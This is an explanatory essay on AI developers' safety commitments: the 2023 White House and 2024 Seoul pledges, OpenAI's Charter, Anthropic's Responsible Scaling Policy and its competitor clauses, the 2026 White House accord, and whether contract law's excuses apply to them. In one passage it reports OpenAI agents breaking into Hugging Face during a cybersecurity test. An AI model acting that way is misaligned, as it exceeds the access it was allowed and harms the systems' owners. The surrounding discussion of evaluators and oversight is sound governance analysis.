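# Can a faster competitor excuse an AI developer from a promised safety pause or evaluation?

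## What have AI developers promised about pausing and testing?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions in almost any field and carry out long tasks without supervision. The best-known American ones are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta and xAI (Grok). Several of them have warned that their products could do great harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by breaking into computer systems without being told to. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a leaked prospectus for its share sale.

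Laws on pausing and testing AI are recent and patchy, so for most of the past decade the public has had to rely on what companies said they would do. A developer makes a safety commitment when it publicly says it will take, or refrain from, particular steps to limit severe risks from its models. Some of these commitments concern slowing down or stopping. Developers have since weakened some of them, and one reason they give is that their competitors did not slow down. In US contract law, the doctrine of impracticability can excuse a party from a contractual duty when an unexpected event undermines a basic assumption of the deal and makes performance unreasonably hard. Whether the doctrine fits a careful developer with a careless rival depends first on what the developer promised and to whom.

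### Duties to test and duties to hold back

People tend to confuse evaluation requirements with pause commitments. An evaluation requirement means the developer must test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before going further. A pause commitment means the developer must stop or delay training or release until stated safeguards are in place. A company can roughly plan for the staff, computing power and time that a test takes. A pause is harder to plan for because it lasts until the safeguards exist, and if nobody knows how to build them, nobody can say how long the company will have to wait while others sell.

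On 21 July 2023 President Biden announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the seven committed to "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release", carried out partly by independent experts and covering biosecurity and cybersecurity, among other risks. They also committed to share information about risks with each other and with governments, let outsiders find and report flaws, publish their systems' capabilities and limitations, and protect unreleased model weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make up a model). In September 2023 eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, made the same commitments.

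The word "before" in the testing promise means that a developer may not release a model it has not yet tested. But the list sets no standard that the model must meet. A company could find something alarming in its tests and release the model anyway without breaking the promise to test. The promise covers only testing, although it appears under a heading about ensuring that products are safe before the public gets them, which a reader could fairly take to imply more. Similarly, the companies agreed that it is important to release model weights only after considering the security risks, but they did not say what they should do if the risks turn out to be large.

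The government that secured these promises did not treat them as law either. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and when the second group joined, the White House described the commitments as a bridge to government action. An article in the National Law Review noted that no government action enforces them. It also reported that industry leaders thought the commitments matched what the seven companies were already doing. If so, the promises required little change, and keeping them in 2023 is weak evidence of what a company would do once a promise began to harm its interests.

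The best example of a pause commitment is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies agreed to in May 2024 at an AI summit in Seoul held by the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea. The list of companies was more international than the American one. It included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, as well as Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI from China.

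Under the Seoul commitments, each company assesses the severe risks that a model might pose and sets thresholds, which are levels of risk it would consider intolerable unless reduced. It then explains which safeguards will keep the risk below those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches them anyway. The last step is a pause, in which the companies commit, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the thresholds.

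Suppose a developer has decided not to tolerate a model that gives an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon, and its testers find that a new model does. The developer trains the model to refuse and adds filters, but the testers get round both. If nothing else works, the developer has promised to stop. The word "develop" in that promise means it must stop work on the model as well as keep it off the market. The sentence containing the promise makes no exception for a company whose rivals carry on.

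The commitment is strongly worded but leaves companies a good deal of discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, and although the text encourages it to consult outsiders, including its home government, the company ordinarily decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The pause also depends on testing, because a developer that tests badly or late may never find out that its duty to stop has begun. Anthropic had already published a policy with the same basic structure, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and has revised it since.

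### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In April 2018, when OpenAI was still a non-profit research laboratory with no significant product, it published a Charter setting out how it would pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It worried that the final stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety precautions. So it pledged that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it.

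The Charter goes further than the Seoul text in one respect, because OpenAI promised to help a rival as well as stop competing with it. It is looser in other respects. OpenAI gave one example of when the duty might begin, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and left the specifics to case-by-case agreements. It did not say who would judge whether another project was value-aligned, or how anyone would measure its chance of success, so a company could easily answer both questions in its own favour. A company that doubts its rival's values has no duty under the pledge, however close that rival is to success.

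The pledge was still on OpenAI's website in 2025, when the company was one of the largest commercial AI developers, and OpenAI has continued to compete with the others. This does not by itself prove that OpenAI broke its promise, since it may believe that nobody has met the condition, but it does show that the pledge barely constrains a company that has not chosen to apply it.

Under OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a careful rival's progress obliges the company to stop competing, whereas developers who loosen their safeguards usually cite a rival's progress as the reason for going ahead. The Charter shows that OpenAI had already thought about being overtaken, so it would be hard for the company to argue later that it had never imagined a competitor's success.

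### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

These promises became less abstract in July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over long tasks) broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. The agents were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could have done catastrophic damage, and that every frontier company should act as if the break-in had been its own. He also thought that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, so much that progress could become too fast for anyone to control. He concluded that the industry had to improve its models more slowly.

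Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. He said explicitly that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so it is not a pause commitment. His plan had three parts. Frontier companies would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed immediately and unilaterally to admitting evaluators. The other two parts need agreement from other companies and governments, and Amodei promised nothing on their behalf.

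An embedded evaluator is someone from an outside organisation who works inside the company with access much like an employee's. Amodei gave METR, a research group that tests AI models, as an example of a suitable organisation, and compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. The evaluators' job is to check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the resulting models. That last task goes well beyond the testing that companies promised in 2023. An ordinary outside evaluation examines a nearly finished model shortly before release, as in the evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 that METR summarised on 22 September 2026. An evaluator who works inside the company for months can see how it made the model and can notice if it drops a test without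 saying so.

Anthropic has acted on the promise. In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also proposed legislation to require embedded evaluators, risk assessments, audits and limits on speed, and described voluntary steps Anthropic had taken in the same direction and hoped "to formalize over time".

The November essay was less favorable to stopping altogether. Amodei called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then develop advanced AI first. He added in brackets that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is arguably a pause commitment, but a very weak one, because it depends on the company's own beliefs and includes no threshold or test that an outsider could use to tell whether the condition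 had been met.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed a short document at the White House. Amodei signed for Anthropic, chief executives Sundar Pichai and Mark Zuckerberg for Google and Meta, president Greg Brockman for OpenAI, and founder Elon Musk for xAI. The sixth executive was Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which mainly makes AI chips. Amazon and Microsoft, both among the seven companies of 2023, did not sign. Most people call the document the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name follows an order Trump issued the same day, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in federal usage. Trump published the accord on his social media site, Truth Social, and the American Presidency Project, an archive at the University of California, Santa Barbara,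 has a copy.

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text, under the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Its core is a set of "four layers of controls and audits" for each company:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack into systems.
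2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Under the four layers, the Washington signatories promised to monitor, check, audit and report, and to remedy any problems they find, but they set no level of danger at which a company must stop training or withhold a model. The promise to remedy problems could imply a pause when a problem can't be fixed, but the signatories did not write that down, as the Seoul companies did.

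News reports differ on how firmly the document binds the companies. According to webindia123, it "mandates" the four layers. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, wrote that companies "should" establish them, while the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, said the document only urges companies to do so. The signatories use firmer language in the closing lines, where they say that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time and that, whether or not anyone requires it, "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

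The accord has no penalties and no deadlines, even for appointing an auditor. Mascellino noted that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that Trump planned to name someone to oversee the agreement and had suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". They added that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before.

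Trump told reporters that the accord would be "morally binding" and likened it to a constitution. People usually call a promise morally binding to distinguish it from one that a court would enforce, though Trump may have meant only that the companies should take it seriously. He showed little interest in enforcing anything himself. Earlier the same day, he had said that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology and described the contest with China as a race with no second place. Amodei called the accord only "a start". Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told Rugaber and colleagues that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" that push developers into unsafe decisions.

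A developer can hold back without having promised to. The day before the signing, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model". But a company that stops voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses, so a promise matters when the company would rather continue.

### Contracts, breaches and excuses

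A contract is a promise, or an exchange of promises, that a court will enforce. A party that fails to do what it promised when it is due commits a breach, and the court will usually order it to pay the other side for the loss. A legal excuse removes the duty in particular circumstances, so failing to perform is not a breach. For example, if a painter agrees to paint a portrait and dies before starting, the painter's estate does not owe damages. In the United States, most contract law is state law, much of it made by judges in individual cases, so the answer in California may differ from the answer in New York. Two texts keep the states' rules fairly similar. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, written by a private body of judges, scholars and lawyers, summarises the general rules, and courts often follow it although it isn't binding. The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) is a model statute,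 and almost every state has enacted its Article 2, which governs sales of goods.

In these terms, a developer that drops a safety commitment because its rivals would not wait is offering an excuse. Does a rival's speed release the developer from its promise? If the promise was only "morally binding", did the developer have a legal duty to be released from?

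## What happened to these promises when rivals moved faster?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten their own promises to address the prospect of a less careful rival. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case. The company wrote a pause commitment into the policy in September 2023 and had revised the policy eight times by July 2026. Anthropic keeps the old versions on its website, so anyone can compare the wording.

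### The pause Anthropic promised in 2023

In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models by AI Safety Level (ASL), a scale based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed its own models at ASL-2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to help an attacker much. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or could do some of what it would need to survive and copy itself without human help. Each higher level required tighter security and tougher checks before release. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models outgrew its safeguards.

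The pause depended on a testing schedule. Anthropic would test a model whenever its effective compute (roughly, the computing power spent on training, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It designed the tests to warn early, with a margin of a sixfold increase in effective compute, so that training could safely continue during testing. If a model set off the warning and the next level's safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. It could resume once it had the safeguards or had shown that the test was too cautious and rewritten it.

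Anthropic also considered the cost of a pause. It promised to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause in model training" and to keep supplying its partners with older models during the pause. Having promised to budget for a pause, the company could not easily claim later that the expense was unexpected.

In a footnote to Version 1.0, Anthropic accepted that a model might move down a level if society's defences improved or if dangerous information became easier to find elsewhere. But it refused to count information available from other companies' language models, because doing so could start a "race to the bottom". It wrote that other models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

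The other passage is an exception for "a situation of extreme emergency", in which Anthropic could envisage "a substantial loosening of these restrictions". In its example, a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, and AI would help with the defence. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments and would make its case publicly as far as it could. The rogue state was only an example, but an ordinary competitor with a better product and weaker safeguards is very different from anything the passage describes.

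Anthropic kept the right to change the policy without the agreement of anyone outside the company. The board had to approve a change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that helps oversee the company, and Anthropic had to publish the change before acting on it. It expected most updates to be small, such as a new level or a revised test.

### A wider exception in 2024

The introduction to version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on 15 October 2024, still called the policy a "public commitment" not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place. Anthropic would still pause training if, before ASL-3 security was in place, a new model became as capable as one that needed it. Version 2.2 (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment.

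Version 2.0 also added a footnote to the paragraph on policy changes. It covered the possibility that another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's Capability Thresholds (levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards) without equivalent protections, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic wrote that it might then lower its own required safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

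This is a competitor clause, a term that lets a developer loosen its safeguards if a rival goes ahead without comparable ones. It was much broader than the 2023 emergency exception because the rival could be an ordinary company, catastrophe did not have to be imminent, and AI did not have to help prevent it. Anthropic no longer had to consult governments before loosening its safeguards, although it did have to lobby the US government. A year earlier, Anthropic had written that other companies' dangerous models did not make its own acceptable. The new footnote allowed that justification if Anthropic's share of the extra risk was small.

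Anthropic did not include the footnote in its list of the update's most notable changes, but *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online comparison of the old and new texts, reproduced it.

The people who designed responsible scaling policies clearly expected from the start that a rival might not wait, and the idea of an exception predates Anthropic's footnote. Holden Karnofsky worked with METR, the model-testing group, to develop the policies in 2023, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), his personal defence of the 2026 rewrite, quotes METR's original post on the subject, in which the group worried that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead. METR suggested that a company could allow itself to continue in some such situations if it had exhausted other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation.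 The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's footnote requires neither the exhaustion of other remedies nor such a blunt admission.

### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI published a competitor clause on 15 April 2025, in an update to its Preparedness Framework, the company's counterpart to Anthropic's policy. The framework has two thresholds. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model with "High" capability, meaning one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm. If a model could open up entirely new routes, it has "Critical" capability, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards during development.

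If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", OpenAI may adjust these requirements. The announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists four things that the company would do:

1. Confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has actually changed.
2. Acknowledge publicly that it is making an adjustment.
3. Assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
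4. Keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

The last condition requires OpenAI's safeguards to be more protective without specifying the comparison. It most naturally means more protective than the rival's, which is easy to satisfy if the rival has almost none. The condition about overall risk also gets easier to meet the worse the rival behaves, because once anyone can use a dangerous model from another company, one more may add comparatively little risk. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met all four conditions. Its Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, reviews safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

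OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's 2024 footnote in one respect, because it applies only after a rival has released something, whereas Anthropic could act on a prediction that a rival was about to pass a threshold. Neither company wrote an exception for lost customers or a lost lead. If a competitor overtakes OpenAI with a well-protected model, the clause doesn't allow OpenAI to loosen its commitments. Both companies justified their exceptions by arguing that their own restraint would prevent little harm, not that it would put them at too great a disadvantage.

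### How the pause commitment ended

Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections among its own plans, but moved many of the more demanding safeguards for future models to the industry list, including protection of model weights against hackers working for governments. It wrote of these recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promised to delay development in two situations that depend on what competitors are doing, but no longer promised to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind.

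In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, explain the change as a reversal of the starting point. Under the old policy, they write, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Under the new policy, it begins with weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic therefore no longer has to point to a reckless rival in order to relax its safeguards, and somebody must now point to careful rivals or a big lead before it has to delay.

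Anthropic said its main reason for dropping the pause was a collective action problem. It argued that the danger to society depends on all developers together, and that if one stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that "Although this situation has not yet arisen, it looks likely enough" that the company wanted to prepare for it. The same sentence appears in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. By its own account, Anthropic dropped the pause because of something it expected rivals to do but they had not yet done, which matters a great deal for any legal excuse.

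Competition was also only part of the explanation. In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite:

- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that it was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before they ended.
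- The political climate had turned against regulation, and governments had begun to put competitiveness and growth first.
- A single company might find the safeguards for the most capable models impossible to build. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which described its highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

The ambiguity of a biology test and the difficulty of keeping out the world's best hackers don't depend on what OpenAI or Google is doing, except that a company with no competitors could take as long as it liked to improve its security.

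Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year, put even less weight on recent events. He saw the change "first and foremost" as a correction of design flaws, and said the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery. The old policy implied that Anthropic would need to protect its most capable models from state-backed attackers, and the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of building such models within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing, potentially for years, or doing something equally drastic, which he did not think Anthropic should do alone.

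The pause commitment had therefore started to look burdensome, which put pressure on the testing as well. Williams and Freund explain that a company has a reason not to declare that a model has reached a threshold if it must then adopt very expensive safeguards or stop. Anthropic's treatment of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much room there was for judgement. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced on its policy updates page that the model had not reached the threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, but conceded that this was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessment was "more subjective than we would like". To its credit, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and the company's duty to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risks of a model that reached it.

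Anthropic has since restored some language about pausing. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, and described the edit as minor. In version 3.4, Anthropic wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the policy does not require it. But any company is free to stop its own work, and an outsider could rarely show that Anthropic had failed to consider stopping. The July version also changed the threshold for AI that automates AI research. If progress is steady or slowing overall, Anthropic will not treat the threshold as crossed merely because progress would have been far slower without AI tools. The company says it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which it has found difficult to define.

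### Commitments that held

The same policy also led Anthropic to accept burdens while it was competing hard. In May 2025 it applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, although it wasn't sure that the model needed them. These included classifiers, separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers and block material that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Karnofsky says staff had to build the classifiers into the company's products, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, decide who should be exempt, and make sure that partners selling the models used the same protections. He believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without something very like the policy.

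Anthropic reported that it had done this alone and "at reasonable costs". That is good evidence that a safety commitment can survive competition, at least when the company knows how to keep it and has the resources, but weaker evidence about a long pause. In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, explaining that such theft mattered little to the dangers the standard was meant to address. That may well be right, but the company still made the standard easier to meet shortly before or after meeting it.

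OpenAI has held back too, halting the rollout of a new model over safety concerns in September 2026 while Anthropic, Google and others were competing for the same customers. A developer that can do this voluntarily will have trouble arguing that competition makes every delay impossible. Still, halting one model's release is a smaller sacrifice than stopping all work on more capable models until someone invents the right safeguards.

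As for whether companies do the testing they promise, Anthropic reviewed its own first year under the policy in October 2024 and reported a few failures to meet its full requirements:

- It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced some of the tests named in the policy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage might have required.
- It left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
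- In one area of risk, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin.

Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk. The missing techniques seem the most serious lapse, since a test that fails to draw out a dangerous ability can make a model look safer than it is. The company promised to track those gaps. Most of its other remedies relaxed the rules. It doubled the interval between tests to six months and dropped the fixed margin. Its reasons included that the short deadline had pushed its teams to test often rather than well, and none concerned a rival.

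Anthropic was reviewing its own compliance, so the result is probably generous, although a company that only wanted to look good would be unlikely to have admitted being three days late. The review shows that Anthropic took the testing schedule fairly seriously, but not whether it would have paused, because the duty to pause never arose during the period covered.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

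Many of Anthropic's critics and defenders agree that it was right to drop the pause commitment. They disagree about whether the commitment was a promise that Anthropic was wrong to break.

Williams and Freund were unhappy with the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. They argue that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pause commitment, honour it and fall behind. It could keep the commitment and use the competitor clause when the time came, which would tempt it to understate its own contribution to the danger. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why, and instead offer regular reports on its models' risks and a public list of safety goals. They thought the last option was best, since it is "better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that won't be followed".

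They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they pointed out that the competitor clause had made all its commitments conditional in principle. But they still saw drawbacks in the change. The old commitment had made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and an actual pause would have been a convincing signal that the danger was serious. They also worried that other companies, many of which had modelled their policies on Anthropic's, would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own.

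The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts much of this. He thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, and thought this more honest than breaking them quietly later. But he concluded that the company "importantly broke promises, that people relied upon", and that this would make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. In his view, a company can be right to break a promise and still owe something for having made it. Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, and who took a similar position. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic should abandon it and be held accountable for the broken promise.

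There is unusually good evidence that people believed Anthropic's policy bound it to pause. Mowshowitz quotes an exchange in which someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the 2023 pause commitment, and said that the critic could not have read the policy. Habryka reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast", like Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he could not give in to the Sirens. Even Karnofsky, who thinks the rewrite was right, agrees that people easily got this impression and writes that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

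According to Mowshowitz, Hubinger has since defended his statement by saying that he was describing where the policy drew its lines and never said that Anthropic would not move them. That is consistent with the policy, which had always allowed the company to amend it. But it does not answer a listener who worried that Anthropic might not stop. If the company could remove the duty to pause whenever it was about to apply, the listener had good reason to doubt Anthropic, and Hubinger's answer encouraged them to drop that doubt.

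The competitor clause is a weaker defence than it appears. Mowshowitz notes that the 2024 footnote covered a rival that had reached a dangerous level of capability first, or was about to, without proper safeguards. Under version 3.0, Anthropic may reach that level first itself. He also thought Anthropic was arguably in the lead by then, which makes it hard to describe the company as a victim of faster rivals. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it can't have been relying on the footnote when it dropped the pause. It used its general power to change the policy, which didn't depend on what rivals did.

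Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, gave an explanation closer to the legal idea of an excuse. He wrote that the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like" and had expected better prospects for policy and for coordination between developers. Someone seeking release from a contract might similarly argue that everyone involved had expected different conditions. But Anthropic did not need anyone to release it, because it had written a policy that its own board could amend by a vote. The question of excuse arises only if a promise that a company can amend in this way is legally binding at all.

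## Is a published safety commitment a contract?

A published safety commitment is usually not a contract. A developer that posts a safety policy, calls it voluntary and keeps the right to rewrite it has probably made no contract with the people who read it, so it can drop the policy without needing an excuse under contract law. The answer is less clear for employees, donors and customers who gave the company something because of what it said, and different again when the company made a safety promise to a regulator to get something it wanted.

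### What turns a promise into a contract

US courts ask how a reasonable person would have understood a promise, whatever the speaker privately meant. In 1999 a federal judge in New York dismissed John Leonard's claim to a fighter jet that a Pepsi commercial seemed to offer for seven million "Pepsi Points". She thought no reasonable viewer would have taken the offer seriously.

Safety policies are much more serious than that. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a testing schedule and a list of safeguards, and one of the company's researchers publicly called the conditions for a pause "very clear". But developers and governments have also described their promises in words that suggest they aren't legally binding, such as "voluntary" in 2023 and "morally binding" for the White House accord of 2026. A reader would naturally take a "voluntary commitment" to mean one that nobody can enforce, although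 the word is a little ambiguous, since people enter ordinary contracts voluntarily too.

A promise ordinarily also needs consideration, something given in exchange for it. If a woman promises her nephew a car for his birthday, she can change her mind. If she promises him the car for painting her house, and he paints it, she owes him the car. The second promise is part of a bargained contract, an enforceable agreement in which each side gives something for the other's promise or act. Under the Restatement, the person making the promise must have sought something in return, and the other person must have given it in exchange for the promise. It isn't enough that she benefits from the promise in some other way.

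Most safety commitments fail at this point. A developer may well gain from a good policy, because it reassures customers, attracts staff and perhaps puts off regulation. But the developer doesn't ask readers to do anything in exchange. The same is true of the promises seven companies made to the White House in 2023. The government did not agree not to regulate the companies in return, and it described the commitments as a step towards binding rules.

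It is also unclear who would sue. A company owes a contractual duty to someone in particular, and damages depend on what that person has lost. An ordinary member of the public loses no money when a developer cancels a promised test. Someone later hurt by the untested model would have a real loss, but their complaint would be more about the injury than about the broken promise.

Finally, a promise has to limit the person who makes it. In the California Supreme Court's *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the majority took an example from a leading treatise, a promise to do something "if I want to when the time arrives". Lawyers call such a promise illusory because it leaves the speaker as free as before. A pause commitment that a company can delete when it would apply looks rather similar.

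But the power to amend a promise does not always make the promise illusory. According to the California Supreme Court, a company can keep that power if it is subject to limits, such as fairness and reasonable notice. Anthropic's 2023 policy had some limits, since changes needed board approval and advance publication. A court could therefore find that Anthropic had promised to follow the policy until it properly adopted and published another one. That promise would be small, and it would still lack an exchange.

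### When a promise to the public is binding

The best-known counterexample is an English case involving the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company. During an influenza epidemic in the early 1890s, the company sold a rubber ball containing carbolic acid, whose vapour customers inhaled. It advertised a £100 reward for anyone who caught influenza after using the ball three times a day for two weeks, and said it had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show its sincerity. Louisa Carlill used the ball as directed, caught influenza and asked for the £100.

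In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, the Court of Appeal made the company pay. The judges held that a company can make an offer to the whole world and that anyone can accept it by meeting the advertisement's conditions, without telling the company first. Carlill had given consideration by going to the trouble of using the ball, and the company gained from the sales the advertisement encouraged. The decision doesn't bind American courts, but they treat public offers of a reward in much the same way.

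In *Carlill*, the court rejected the objection that a promise to everyone is a promise to no one, because the people who do what the company asks identify themselves. The company's £1,000 deposit has a rough parallel in Anthropic's 2023 statement that it would manage its finances to support a pause. Each made the company's promise look more serious. But the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company wanted people to buy and use its product and told them exactly how to qualify for the reward, whereas Anthropic did not ask readers of its policy to do anything. A closer parallel is a bug bounty, in which a company offers money to outsiders who find flaws in its systems. Someone who finds a flaw under the bounty's rules has a good argument that the company must pay.

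The other route, promissory estoppel, does not require an exchange. As section 90 of the Restatement describes it, a court may enforce a promise if the speaker should have expected someone to act on it, someone did, and injustice would otherwise follow. For example, a company might promise a job to a woman in another state, then withdraw the offer after she has quit her old job and moved. She may have given the company nothing in return, but she is worse off because she believed its promise.

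Courts can limit what they award in such cases. In *Kajima/Ray Wilson v. Los Angeles County Metropolitan Transportation Authority* (2000), the agency had wrongly denied a contract to a builder that was the lowest responsible bidder. The California Supreme Court allowed the builder to recover the cost of preparing its bid but not the profit it would have made. A safety researcher who succeeded with a similar claim might recover lost salary, but a judge would be much less likely to order the company to stop training its next model.

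Employees probably have the best claim of this kind. Suppose a researcher turned down a better-paid job elsewhere because Anthropic had said it would pause if its safeguards fell behind. Oliver Habryka reports that Anthropic staff repeatedly described the policy as binding, which suggests that some people inside the company saw it that way. The company could reply that the policy plainly allowed amendments, so it wasn't reasonable to rely on the promise to pause lasting forever. That reply seems strong against someone who had read the policy, but weaker if a manager had told the researcher during recruitment that the company would never remove the promise.

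A customer would have more difficulty. A bank that chose Claude over ChatGPT because of Anthropic's safety policy would normally have signed a written contract, and such contracts commonly state that they contain the whole agreement. If the bank wanted the policy to bind Anthropic, it could have asked to include it in the contract. Investors may also have relied on a safety promise, but they don't necessarily lose money when a company abandons a costly one, and those who do can use other laws.

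### Pacific Bell's promise of job security

The managers who sued Pacific Bell, a Californian telephone company, had relied on a policy that it later dropped to compete better. In 1986 the company promised its managers "employment security", which meant it would retrain and reassign them even if it abolished their jobs. It said it would keep the policy unless a change materially affected its ability to achieve its business plan. In an explanation quoted in the dissent, the company told managers that this condition referred to a serious financial situation and was "not intended to be an 'easy out'".

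In January 1990 the chief executive warned managers that market conditions might force the company to end the policy. In October 1991 the company announced that it would do so on 1 April 1992, to be more flexible and compete more successfully. It offered better pensions to managers who stayed and severance packages to many who left. Sixty former managers sued, but 52 had signed away their claims, so the case concerned only the other eight.

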